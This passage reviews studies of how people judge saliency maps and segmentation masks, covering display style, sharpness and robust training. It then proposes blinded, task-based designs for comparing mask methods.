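There seems to be no published study that varies only the sharpness of a mask, or only the accuracy of its edge, and measures what people prefer or how well they do on a task, though a more thorough search might find one. Two studies come close.

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps as heatmaps, contour lines or binary masks, with 30 people per style. In each of 60 trials, a participant saw one map in nine versions with different thresholds or colour limits and selected those that captured the object faithfully. Display style made little difference when the map fitted the object poorly, but as the fit improved, the number of accepted versions grew nearly twice as fast for heatmaps as for binary masks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that viewers can ignore the faint areas of a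 heatmap, whereas a binary mask gives every included pixel the same weight.

People also accepted maps more readily when the maps' values were close to binary, which seems to favour sharp masks. But this was measured by the entropy of the values, which ignores their position in the image, and the maps with low entropy differed from the others in more than their edges. Viewers were more forgiving of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little, as in the study by Mohseni and colleagues.

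Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared gradient maps from three versions of a classifier. The first was trained normally, the second was trained to resist small malicious changes to the image, and the third was trained like the second but had a blurring step inside the network. They showed the maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, in random order and without naming the versions. 58 percent chose the map from the version with blurring as the most comprehensible, 27 percent chose the one from the resistant version without blurring, and 15 percent chose the one from the normally trained version. Participants often called the maps from the resistant version without blurring "sharper but incomplete".

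The result gives reason not to assume that people prefer sharper-looking maps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sharpness, because the three maps explain three different classifiers. The images came from two datasets and were only about 30 pixels wide, which leaves little room for an edge to be blurred or misplaced. The students also reported which map they liked, which may have little to do with whether it helped them.

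### What a usable comparison needs

The images should be a random sample, drawn before anyone has seen the masks. With fourteen images, viewers would have to prefer one method on at least twelve for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. A figure in a paper can still include hand-picked examples of interesting failures if it labels them as hand-picked.

The masks from all methods need the same colour scale with the same limits, preferably plain black to white, and should appear beside the photograph instead of on top of it. The figure could also include enlarged crops from random points along the object's outline to make errors of a few pixels visible.

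Viewers shouldn't know which method made which mask. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) describes a study in which participants ranked maps from seven methods for each of seven artworks, in an order randomised for each person. But they first marked the relevant regions themselves, which may have led them to favour maps that resembled their own markings. Hiding the method names is less effective with specialists, who can recognise a Grad-CAM map by its blur.

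The most important change is to give people a task before asking which mask they prefer. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at heatmaps for photographs with at least two objects and had to say which object each map was for, learning the correct answer only after giving their own. A map that spills from one object onto the other makes this harder, so the task penalises large leaks. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) used random images from 150 classes and first asked people to name the object from one heatmap and the part of the image it revealed. The study limited the revealed area so that no method could gain by showing more. Participants then saw the full photograph and chose the clearest of four maps. Because people can also recognise an object by its silhouette, a precise outline can help in this task for the wrong reason.

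Neither task is fine enough to test an edge. A finer task could use a hand-built classifier whose evidence ends exactly at the object's border. Viewers would see a mask and two marked points, one 3 pixels inside the border and one 3 pixels outside, and say which point the classifier uses. The evaluator would vary only the mask's blur and the position of its edge, each separately. Viewers could only guess with mask A, where both points have the value 1, or mask C, where both have the value 0. With mask B, which is blurred, the values are 0.575 and 0.425, so a careful viewer might answer correctly.
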